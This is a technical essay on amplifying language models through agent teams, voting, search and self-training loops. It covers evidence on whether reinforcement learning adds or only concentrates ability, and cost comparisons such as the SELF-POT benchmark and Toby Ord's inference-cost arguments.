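The writer Ramez Naam doubts that large numbers of agents can solve much harder problems. He distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. If it grows as the number of agents to the power 0.1, doubling output takes 1,024 times as many. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output. Naam finds that returns are logarithmic or worse in the clearest evidence from larger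 teams, while forecasts of runaway AI progress assume far better returns from adding AI researchers. He acknowledges that there is little data and that the pattern could change.

Naam's claim is compatible with Ord's. Ord estimates how much sooner a team reaches a given goal, while Naam asks how much harder a goal it can reach. If each extra point on a test takes ten times as much work as the last, even a team that divides its work perfectly will gain only one point for each tenfold increase in size. Steep diminishing returns can therefore come from the difficulty of the problems rather than from poor teamwork.

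The results for small teams partly support Naam. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, adding teams of the same size raises the best score in proportion to √(ln N), which is slower than logarithmic growth. Returns may diminish more slowly when a task has many separate things to find. A coordinated team from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, using Claude Mythos Preview, kept finding new software vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate as it used more tokens. That result shows the value of running a team for longer, not of making it larger.

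Some evidence also suggests that teams can be more capable than single agents. In a September 2026 paper, researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams outscored single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. Understanding AI reports that only the team completed one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way.

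Wang and colleagues' tasks are of this kind. On the KDA chip program, eight of the ten teams beat the best of 100 independent agents, so running more agents did not make up for the lack of sharing. On the one task where the researchers tested longer attempts, doubling an agent's time from six hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. An agent that has stopped making progress may need another agent's idea more than it needs more time. The experiment doesn't settle whether more time could replace sharing, because no single agent was given the 120 hours that a team of ten used.

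## Training the gains back into the model

A team of agents leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next problem of the same kind takes just as much computation. Training can keep some of the gain:

1. Run the model with search, voting or a checker, so that it gives better answers than it would alone.
2. Train the model to produce those better answers directly. This step is called distillation.
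3. Repeat with the improved model.

### Origins of the loop

Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced this loop in 2017 for the game Hex and called it expert iteration. A tree search chose strong moves, and a network learned to imitate them. The improved network then guided the next search, making it stronger.

AlphaGo Zero did the same for Go. In the earlier three-move example, the network gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and after 18 simulations the search had visited them 7, 10 and 1 times. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the shares of visits, 0.39, 0.56 and 0.06, so that next time it gives B the highest probability before any search. The network also learns to predict the winner of each game.

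Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification, a version for questions that have no score. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of a model and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer in a single step, and the person can use copies of the improved model on harder questions. The aim was to train models safely on tasks too hard for anyone to judge directly. In 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the idea on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding shortest paths, with a simple program in place of the person. The model learned about as well as one trained on the correct answers.

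### Two conditions

Training on amplified answers improves the model only if they are better than its own. AlphaGo Zero tested for improvement by requiring a new network to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before replacing it. Voting also improves on the model's answers to yes-or-no questions if the model is right more than half the time. If it is right 60% of the time, a vote over 11 attempts is right 75% of the time. If training raises the model's own accuracy to that 75%, a new vote over 11 attempts is right 97% of the time.

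Errors also mustn't build up from one round of training to the next. Suppose a question splits into ten parts, and the model gets each part right 99% of the time. The combined answer is right about 90% of the time. If the model learns to answer such questions directly with that accuracy, and a harder question splits into ten of them, the combined answer is right only about 37% of the time. AlphaGo Zero was protected against this because the rules of Go determined the winner of every game, whatever the network predicted.

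### Training on answers that turned out right

In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues applied the loop to written reasoning with STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). The model writes a chain of thought for each question, and the system keeps the chains that reach the known answer. When the model gets a question wrong, the system gives it the answer as a hint, and the model writes a chain that leads to that answer. The system then trains on both kinds of chain, with the hints removed. Each round of training restarts from the original model to limit overfitting.

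With this method, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, improved from 36.6% to 72.5% on multiple-choice common-sense questions, about the level of a fine-tuned GPT-3 some 30 times larger. On grade-school mathematics it improved only from 3.1% to 10.7%. A weak model produces few correct chains of reasoning to learn from. The system also keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, which is easy on multiple-choice questions with five options.

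### Using the majority answer as the label

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, removed the need for known answers. The 540-billion-weight PaLM answered each training question 32 times. The researchers kept every chain of thought that reached the most common answer, right or wrong, and trained PaLM on those chains. On grade-school mathematics the results were:

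| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 56.5% | 73.5% |
| Vote | 74.4% | 82.1% |

The often-quoted rise from 74.4% to 82.1% compares voting before training with voting after it. Single-answer accuracy rose by 17 points, from 56.5% to 73.5%, which is almost what voting achieved before training. Training therefore moved nearly all of the vote's benefit into the weights, and voting then added another 8.6 points. After training, a vote over five samples was more accurate than a vote over 32 had been before.

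Wrong majorities did limited damage because they tended to be narrow and so added fewer training examples. A question contributes 30 examples if 30 of 32 chains agree, but only 9 if the winning answer gets 9 votes. Accuracy also rose on tests not used in training, for example from 68.8% to 79.2% on one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

The gains also transferred to smaller models. A PaLM with 62 billion weights, trained on the large model's reasoning chains, scored 57.4% on the mathematics problems when it gave one answer per problem, slightly above the large model without this training.

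There was already a sign that training had a drawback, a loss of variety in the model's output. Voting used a sampling temperature of 0.7 before training but worked best at 1.2 afterwards, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the reduced variety.

### Reinforcement learning with a checker

Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model without worked examples, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For each training question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked each one's final answer and format. This sampling and checking is a form of amplification, and training puts its results into the model's weights in small steps.

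The algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer i gets reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

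Over about 10,000 training steps, the model's answers grew much longer, and it began to stop, reconsider and try other approaches, though nobody had shown it how.

### Training on agreement alone

In 2025, Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards an attempt if it matches the model's most common answer to the question. After training on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME without their answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-answer accuracy on those problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. The trained model scored higher than the original had with voting, which is possible because practice on questions where the vote is right can change the vote on others. But because this is a Qwen model, random rewards might have produced part of the gain too.

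Internal Coherence Maximization, which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues introduced the same year, looks for agreement across different questions. It assigns labels such as "true" and "false" to a whole set of claims and gives the assignment a score:

α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is needed because the first alone could reward labelling everything "true". The search starts with a few random labels, adds claims one at a time, repairs contradictions and mostly keeps changes that raise the score. The model then trains on the resulting labels.

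On tests of mathematical correctness and truthfulness, this method worked about as well as training on the correct labels. But it can only find distinctions that the model already makes, so it did no better than chance when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun.

### How a model becomes confidently wrong

Repeated rounds of voting and training reinforce wrong answers as effectively as right ones. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, a majority vote over 11 attempts is right 25% of the time. After the model is trained on that vote, the next vote is right 3% of the time, so a model that started out unsure now votes for the wrong answer almost every time.

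This also makes the error harder to notice, because the wrong answer now wins nearly unanimously, whereas before training a narrow vote was a sign that the answer needed checking. Keeping only questions with a large majority helps with scattered mistakes, but not with an error that the model made consistently before training.

Using the model's own judgement as the reward has a similar weakness. For example, Davidson and colleagues taught models a changed fact, and those models would have rewarded both the old answer and the new one.

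### The case that training only concentrates ability

With a reliable checker, training avoids this trap, but it may still fail to add anything new. Yue and colleagues designed their comparison to find out. They gave pretrained models and their reinforcement-learned versions the same prompts, without worked examples, and the same sampling settings, with up to 16,384 tokens per answer and up to 1,024 attempts. (For code and for problems with images, both models had already had some post-training.)

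The clearest results come from their own training run on a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, tested on 821 problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in single-answer accuracy came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss of coverage. Over the next 300 steps, single-answer accuracy rose 3.2 points and coverage fell 4.4 points. Six varieties of reinforcement learning gave similar results, though on easier problems some still did slightly better than the pretrained model at 256 attempts.

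In another comparison, the pretrained model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23. Adding randomness to the trained model's sampling didn't close the gap. But a model trained on answers written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its pretrained version at every number of attempts, because DeepSeek-R1 supplied solutions from outside the model.

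*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossing for Qwen3-14B. Training raised the single-answer level by 2.1 points and lowered coverage at 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. The coverage figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

### Are the extra successes lucky?

One objection is that a model with more varied output also makes more varied guesses, so it can find more correct answers by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the correct answer for about 64% of problems.

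Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to school-level problems. They also removed the 12 AIME problems that the model could sometimes answer correctly without reasoning, and the curves still crossed on the remaining 18. Among the hardest problems that the pretrained model solved, five of the six clear cases had at least one sound chain of thought. The curves also crossed in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

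Another 2025 paper, by Xumeng Wen and colleagues, counted an attempt only if the answer was right and a second model judged the reasoning to be right too. By this stricter count, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME even at 1,024 attempts. So guessing probably explains part of the crossing on the AIME, though it can't easily explain the crossing in programming.

### Why coverage falls

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame training on problems that the model can already solve. If a problem's success rate is p, a small improvement raises its coverage at k attempts at the rate

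k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

With 256 attempts, this rate is 256 when p is 0 and almost 0 when p is 1/8. So once a model gets one of eight training attempts right, further training hardly adds to coverage. But it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already favours, which makes other solutions rarer.

They tracked a 7-billion-weight Qwen model through 20 passes over its training problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth, its average single-answer level on two tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the pretrained model had failed 256 times did become solvable, but the model lost a larger number of others. (Some of the "new" successes may just have been rare before.)

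When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, coverage rose above the pretrained model's on the harder tests. Their version of the algorithm makes failed attempts less likely even when no attempt succeeds, which leaves more probability for untried approaches. A refined version solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the pretrained model and 14 after ordinary GRPO. Its single-answer accuracy was slightly lower than GRPO's.

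In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) looked for where in a solution the variety disappears. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, because a program can list every solution. Between steps 50 and 275 of one training run, the single-answer level rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while coverage at 256 attempts fell from 59.6% to 38.5%.

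Late in training, the model rarely started solutions in certain ways. When Zhou and Li supplied only the first number and operation, such as "4 ×", it completed a solution of that kind 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it chose its own start. The earlier model reached 11.3% with the same help, so training had made the model better at finishing solutions that it now rarely started. Mixing some of the earlier weights back in raised the share of distinct solutions it found by 37%, with no loss in single-answer performance.

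In this run, even the late model had higher coverage than the pretrained model, which reached 22.8%. But fewer than 3% of the pretrained model's answers had the required format, so part of what the model learned in later training was how to format its answers.

### Better sampling from the pretrained model

If training mostly concentrates probability on good answers, a better sampling method might do the same without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling. An answer with probability p under the pretrained model is sampled with probability proportional to p^α, with α = 4 in most of the experiments.

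Power sampling raises the probability of a complete answer to the power α, whereas lowering the temperature applies the power to one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which has probability 0.4 and a single continuation, or with B, which has probability 0.6 and three equally likely continuations. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so it picks B 69% of the time. Power sampling gives A the same weight, but B's three answers have a total weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it picks A 57% of the time. It favours a first step that leads to one likely answer over a step that leads to many unlikely ones.

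Nobody can list all possible answers, so the method approximates this distribution:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The system picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The system keeps the old or the new version by a random rule that favours the more probable one.
4. After ten such rewrites, the model goes on to the next block.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results were:

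| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

Power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming, though the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. With several attempts per problem on MATH-500, power sampling clearly beat the reinforcement-trained model and kept the pretrained model's coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. But lowering the temperature alone gave 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH-500, and power sampling used about nine times as many tokens as a normal answer.

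Later versions are faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. A follow-up with the same main title as Karan and Du's paper, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), restarts the text where the model is least sure of the next token, rather than at a random point.

The method did much worse on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried it on a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. On MATH-500 it raised the score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On the AIME it brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Karan and Du's result therefore holds for problems where the pretrained model's most likely answers are often right, but not in general.

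Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of the trained model was needed to reproduce its gains. They had the pretrained model write the text, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This changed only 4% of tokens and raised single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just forcing the pretrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, produced a third of the gain. With 256 attempts, the combined models solved 67.5% of the problems, and the trained model solved 61.4%.

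So the pretrained model can carry out most of the steps, and training adds a small number of good decisions. Those decisions weren't easy to imitate, since fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit.

Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the matter. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes the output but not the internal patterns associated with arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) finds 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and present at the end.

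### The case that training can add ability

The best-known counterexample is ProRL, from Liu and colleagues at Nvidia in 2025. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, and took measures to keep its output varied. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that coverage kept growing on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others. On one unfamiliar type of puzzle, the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model solved nearly every case. This shows that reinforcement learning can go beyond its starting model, but that model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers and was not simply a pretrained one.

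The same qualification applies to most of the evidence from agents. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that on tasks where the model acts, sees the result and acts again, trained models stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew. This held across several models and training algorithms. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent's best result from two attempts beat the starting model's best from 16. Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out the starting model overtaking the trained one later, since Yue and colleagues often found that this happened only at tens or hundreds of attempts. But it makes sense that training would add more for agents, because each action can bring in information that the model didn't have.

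The gains from training also depend on how the task is presented to the model. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) finds that training didn't raise coverage when the model was given only a list of its past moves. When it was given the current position instead, coverage rose well above the starting model's.

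A little help from a teacher model can also raise coverage. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the teacher wrote solutions to about 20 problems in each of three rounds. Average coverage at 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Using the teacher's solutions adds a small amount of distillation, so the gain doesn't come from reinforcement learning alone.

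### Combining old skills into new ones

A model can also gain ability by combining skills it already has. Yuan and colleagues tested this in 2025 with invented text operations with meaningless names. After a model had learned the single operations, reinforcement learning on pairs of them enabled it to handle longer chains, but practice on single operations alone did not.

Other results look contradictory at first:

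- In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning mostly failed on problems that needed both.
- In Park, Kaur and Arora's *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models trained on Countdown went on to solve larger puzzles, including ones whose solutions had a structure absent from the training.
- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had seen some two-part examples beforehand. Without them it made no progress, even though it had the individual skills.

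The results are mostly consistent if reinforcement learning can strengthen a combination of skills only after the model has occasionally succeeded at it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports this with models whose pretraining data the researchers controlled. Reinforcement learning raised coverage at 128 attempts by up to 42% when the problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining. It brought no such gain when pretraining had already covered the problems, or when they were far harder. It also failed to transfer a skill to a kind of context that pretraining had hardly included, but succeeded once such examples made up about 1% of the pretraining data.

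Combined problems therefore seem to be better training material than isolated drills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-weight model trained this way scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the single skills, while practice on single skills helps less with combined tasks. The *Composition-RL* scores are based on one answer per problem, so they may include combinations that the model could already solve occasionally.

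### Three baselines

These experiments compare models with different things, which is why they can seem to disagree:

| Result | Against the pretrained model | Against the same model answering once | Against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM trained on its own majority answers | Better with one answer | Voting adds 8.6 points | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Far better with one answer; coverage not compared | Voting adds 8.8 points on the AIME | Above the average AIME competitor |
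| Yue and colleagues | Better with one attempt, worse with many | Many attempts help the trained model less | Not tested |
| ProRL | Not tested; started from a distilled model | More attempts still help on some tasks | Not tested |
| Karan and Du | Same weights, so no new ability | Better, for about nine times the tokens | Not tested |

The strongest evidence that the loop can make a system better than people still comes from Go. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, and after three days it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

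## What amplification is worth compared with a stronger model

Someone who isn't satisfied with a model's answers can amplify the model or switch to a stronger one. We can compare the two options by asking how much extra training would have given the same gain, or how much a single answer from a stronger model would cost.

### Converting a gain into training compute

In their 2023 survey of ways to improve a trained model, Davidson and colleagues call the first measure the compute-equivalent gain. One calculates it as follows:

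1. Measure the score p of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues used published scores instead of running their own experiments, so they could usually give only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that learned when to call a tool, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. On question answering, Toolformer was compared with a model that had used seven times as much compute, so the lower bound is only sevenfold.

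| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Best of 100 by a verifier's score | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| LATS, an agent that uses tree search | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
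| Training on cleaned data, plus voting | Over 2,000 on two mathematics tests | 10% | Over 64 times |

Most of the enhancements studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. These figures are rough because the method assumes that the larger model makes good use of its training compute, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on too little text for its size by later standards. A better-trained model might have matched Toolformer with less than 20 times the compute. The gains are also narrower than those from more training. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute on tests of following instructions, but nothing on many other language tests.

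The compute-equivalent gain leaves out the cost per answer, which can determine whether amplification or a stronger model is cheaper. Suppose a model cost $50 million to train, the estimate for GPT-4 that Davidson and colleagues cite, and that a chain of thought improves it as much as nine times the training compute would. Training the stronger model would cost $450 million, or $400 million more. If a plain answer from the original model costs 1 cent, an answer with a chain of thought costs 10 cents. A plain answer from the stronger model might cost 3 cents, because a model trained with nine times the compute typically has about three times as many weights. The chain of thought therefore costs 7 cents more per answer and is the cheaper option for up to about 5.7 billion answers. That makes it cheaper for a laboratory working on a few problems, but not necessarily for a popular chatbot, which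 can give more answers than that.

### A small model against one 14 times larger

In 2024, Snell and colleagues tested this trade-off on competition mathematics by giving a small model extra inference compute and comparing it with a model about 14 times larger, keeping the total computation equal. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises this line of work as showing that a smaller model can match or beat a larger one on questions it already solves some of the time. On the hardest questions, the larger model did better.

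The cost of a right answer explains the reversal. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a reliable checker recognises success, a right answer costs c/p on average. A model 14 times as large costs about 14 times as much per token. The small model is therefore cheaper as long as its success rate is more than a fourteenth of the large model's:

| Success rate, small model | Success rate, large model | Cost of a right answer, small | Cost of a right answer, large |
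|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 5 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 200 | 47 |

The unit of cost is one attempt by the small model. As problems get harder, the small model's success rate tends to fall towards zero before the stronger model's does.

These figures leave out the cost of training, which favours the small model. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, and answering takes about two. If both models train on the same D tokens and the large model later writes U tokens, a model with M times fewer weights can write

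M + 3(M − 1) × D/U

times as many tokens for the same total computation. With M = 14, that is 53 times as many if U equals D, and 404 times as many if U is a tenth of D. If people use the models so much that training hardly matters, it is only 14. So amplifying a small model makes most sense when people will use it little, as with search in Jones's Hex players.

However, comparing models at equal computation leaves out the work of moving data in and out of memory. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that counting this work removes much of small models' apparent advantage in best-of-N sampling and long reasoning.

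### SELF-POT: charging for every call

A buyer has to pay for judging and criticism as well as for answers. Yang and colleagues built the benchmark SELF-POT, published in October 2026, to count all of these costs in dollars. They tested five cheaper reasoning models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5) against Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. The 350 tasks were 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming contest problems, 160 tasks in a simulated world of apps, and 30 command-line tasks.

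Each cheaper model answered once, and then tried up to three ways of using more computation:

- **Two answers and a rule.** In mathematics the system takes a vote. In programming it keeps the program that passes the most public examples, the sample inputs and outputs printed with the problem.
- **Three answers and a judge.** The same model reads all three and picks one.
- **Revision.** The model criticises its answer and, if it finds fault, revises it. Only Flash and Qwen3-Next had context windows large enough.

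On the app and command-line tasks, where an agent can't simply discard a failed attempt, the first two methods compared plans and carried out only one, and the third reviewed progress after every two steps.

The average changes from answering once, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Apps | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers and a rule | +0.7 | +6.2 | −4.2 | 0 |
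| Three answers and a judge | +4.0 | −8.6 | −4.6 | 0 |
| Revision | +0.8 | −0.5 | −7.2 | −5.0 |

A single answer could use up to 131,072 tokens, so these figures show what the methods add to a long chain of thought. Voting over two answers could hardly help in mathematics, because the system kept the first answer whenever the two disagreed.

### One set of programs, four scores

The judge's loss in programming looks like evidence that extra attempts do harm. To find the cause, Yang and colleagues took the programs the models had already written and applied other ways of choosing among them. With five models and 100 problems, there were 500 submissions:

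| Choice among the same three programs | Right submissions |
|---|---|
| The model judges | 376 |
| The model judges; if it returns nothing usable, the first non-empty program | 437 |
| Most public examples passed | 453 |
| A perfect choice | 457 |

Answering once gave 419. The system lost 61 of the 77 submissions that separate the judge from the public examples because it ended up with no usable choice, even though it had a correct program. The other 16 came from better choices. Using the public examples also cut the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model.

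Judging is expensive because a reasoning model thinks at length before it gives a verdict. During the benchmark's development, one critique used 58,173 tokens to produce 255 characters of text. In mathematics, where there are no public examples, the judge with the same fallback got 186 of 292 problems right and a three-way vote got 182. That difference could be due to chance, and voting cost 12% to 21% less.

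### Against Opus answering once

The most accurate cheaper set-up used Flash on every kind of task:

| Tasks | Cheaper set-up | Right | Cost per task | Opus right | Opus cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | Three answers and a judge | 52 | $0.176 | 57 | $0.103 |
| Programming (100) | One answer | 99 | $0.013 | 93 | $0.028 |
| Apps (160) | Best of two plans | 82 | $0.020 | 148 | $0.097 |
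| Command line (30) | One answer | 3 | $0.307 | 13 | $1.930 |

In mathematics, amplified Flash was less accurate and more expensive than Opus. Flash's single answers got 46 problems right and cost $0.051 per problem attempted. Amplification added six right answers for an extra $7.50, or $1.25 each, while switching to Opus added 11 for an extra $3.12, or $0.28 each. DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours. At that price, amplified Flash costs $0.088 per problem, which is less than Opus, but each extra right answer costs about $0.63, compared with $0.42 from switching to Opus.

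In programming, the best choice was Flash, a cheap model, without amplification. It got 99 problems right. Six of Opus's seven failed solutions used a common software library that the grading system lacked. With the library installed, Opus also got 99 right, but at twice Flash's cost. The contest problems date from 2023 to 2025, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

SELF-POT ran each set-up only once per task, so the results include some luck. Flash's rise from 46 to 52 in mathematics is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The methods were simple and used at most three answers, so the results provide little evidence about hundreds of attempts. Yang and colleagues also didn't amplify Opus or test mixed teams, such as the one at Cohere in which cheap planners helped a stronger model write code.

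### More effort from agents

The poor results for agents have more than one cause. On the app tasks, MiniMax failed to produce a usable plan or choice in 159 of 160 cases, and GPT-OSS failed in 117 when choosing between two plans. Because these models usually failed to follow the procedure, their results don't show that comparing plans is useless. Flash could follow the procedure, and it completed four more tasks when it chose between two plans. But when it reviewed its own progress every two steps, it completed only 55 tasks, down from 78.

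Other research suggests that the problem goes beyond these methods. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kapoor and colleagues in which higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark. Without tests on similar tasks, we can't assume that more reasoning will make an agent more accurate.

### Toby Ord's argument about cost

Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who estimated the efficiency of agent teams, argues that rising scores make extra inference compute look better than it is. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he points out that developers plot scores against compute on a scale where each step multiplies the compute by ten. A straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress even though each equal gain in score requires a larger increase in compute than the last.

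Suppose a score rises linearly with the logarithm of cost, from 20% at $1 per problem to 80% at $100, which is roughly the slope OpenAI reported for o1. Raising the score from 20% to 30% then costs an extra $1.15 per problem, while raising it from 70% to 80% costs an extra $54.

Brown and colleagues' curves for repeated sampling have much the same shape as OpenAI's chart for o1, so Ord says we can't tell from the chart whether o1 does better than brute force, though he guesses that it does. Better evidence for o1 would be a steeper line or a higher ceiling than repeated sampling gives. In one 2024 test of machine-learning research, people's scores rose more steeply with extra time than the models' scores did.

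Ord's main example is a preview of OpenAI's o3 on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these figures for 100 unpublished puzzles:

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The second run used about 172 times as much compute and gained 11.8 points, so each extra point cost about $38,000. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle. The dollar figures are estimates, because the o3 that OpenAI later released was a different version. ARC Prize has revised them more than once, and by April 2025 the estimate had gone up tenfold (Ord, 2025). The compute ratio is more reliable because it comes from token counts.

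Ord disputes the common reading of the jump from o1's 32% to o3's 88% as three months of progress. He says that no one had tested the two models at the same cost, and that OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on many of the public ARC puzzles.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord adds that a developer pays for training once but for inference at every use. If a system needs 10,000 times as much inference to reach a certain level, work that might have cost $1 an hour costs $10,000 an hour. At that price, the system would have little effect on the economy at first.

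Training isn't always the better use of compute, though. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. He expects most further gains from reasoning models to come from longer reasoning, which makes them more expensive to run.

### Falling prices and problems solved once

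Ord accepted that costs would fall, and estimated that better algorithms and cheaper hardware together cut the cost of a given result about fourfold each year. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction would take about five years. His best guess was that in less than six years AI would beat o3's 88% at the price of human labour.

It took less than two. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 94.5% on these puzzles in September 2026. According to SELF-POT, the model costs at most $1.20 per million output tokens and has a context window of about a million tokens. Even a response that filled the window would cost about $1.20, well below the $5 for a person.

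This weakens Ord's forecast more than his argument. The price fell because newer models need far less computation to solve the puzzles, not because taking 1,024 samples became worth the money. In 2025, ARC Prize's *which ai reasoning model is best* listed the released o3 at 60.8% for $0.50 a puzzle. o3-pro scored 59.3% for $4.16. For routine work, heavy amplification often means paying a lot for results that a better model will soon produce cheaply.

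A high cost is easier to justify for a problem that needs solving only once. The forum post *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series* accepts that costs matter for widespread use, but suggests that a $100,000 query could be worthwhile if it settled an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't. The post left open whether such cases exist. The Navier–Stokes proof is now a good example, because it cost millions of dollars but nobody has to pay for it again. The same is true of a faster algorithm or a new circuit design, as long as someone can check the result.

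Ord's curves also describe averages over a benchmark. For a single problem, the cost c/p may be small or unlimited, and an average score doesn't show which.

### Testing what a model can be made to do

Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. They need to know how much a determined user could achieve, and a test with one attempt per task can badly understate that. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will probably fail such a test, but a user who can make 100 attempts, and tell when one works, will almost certainly succeed.

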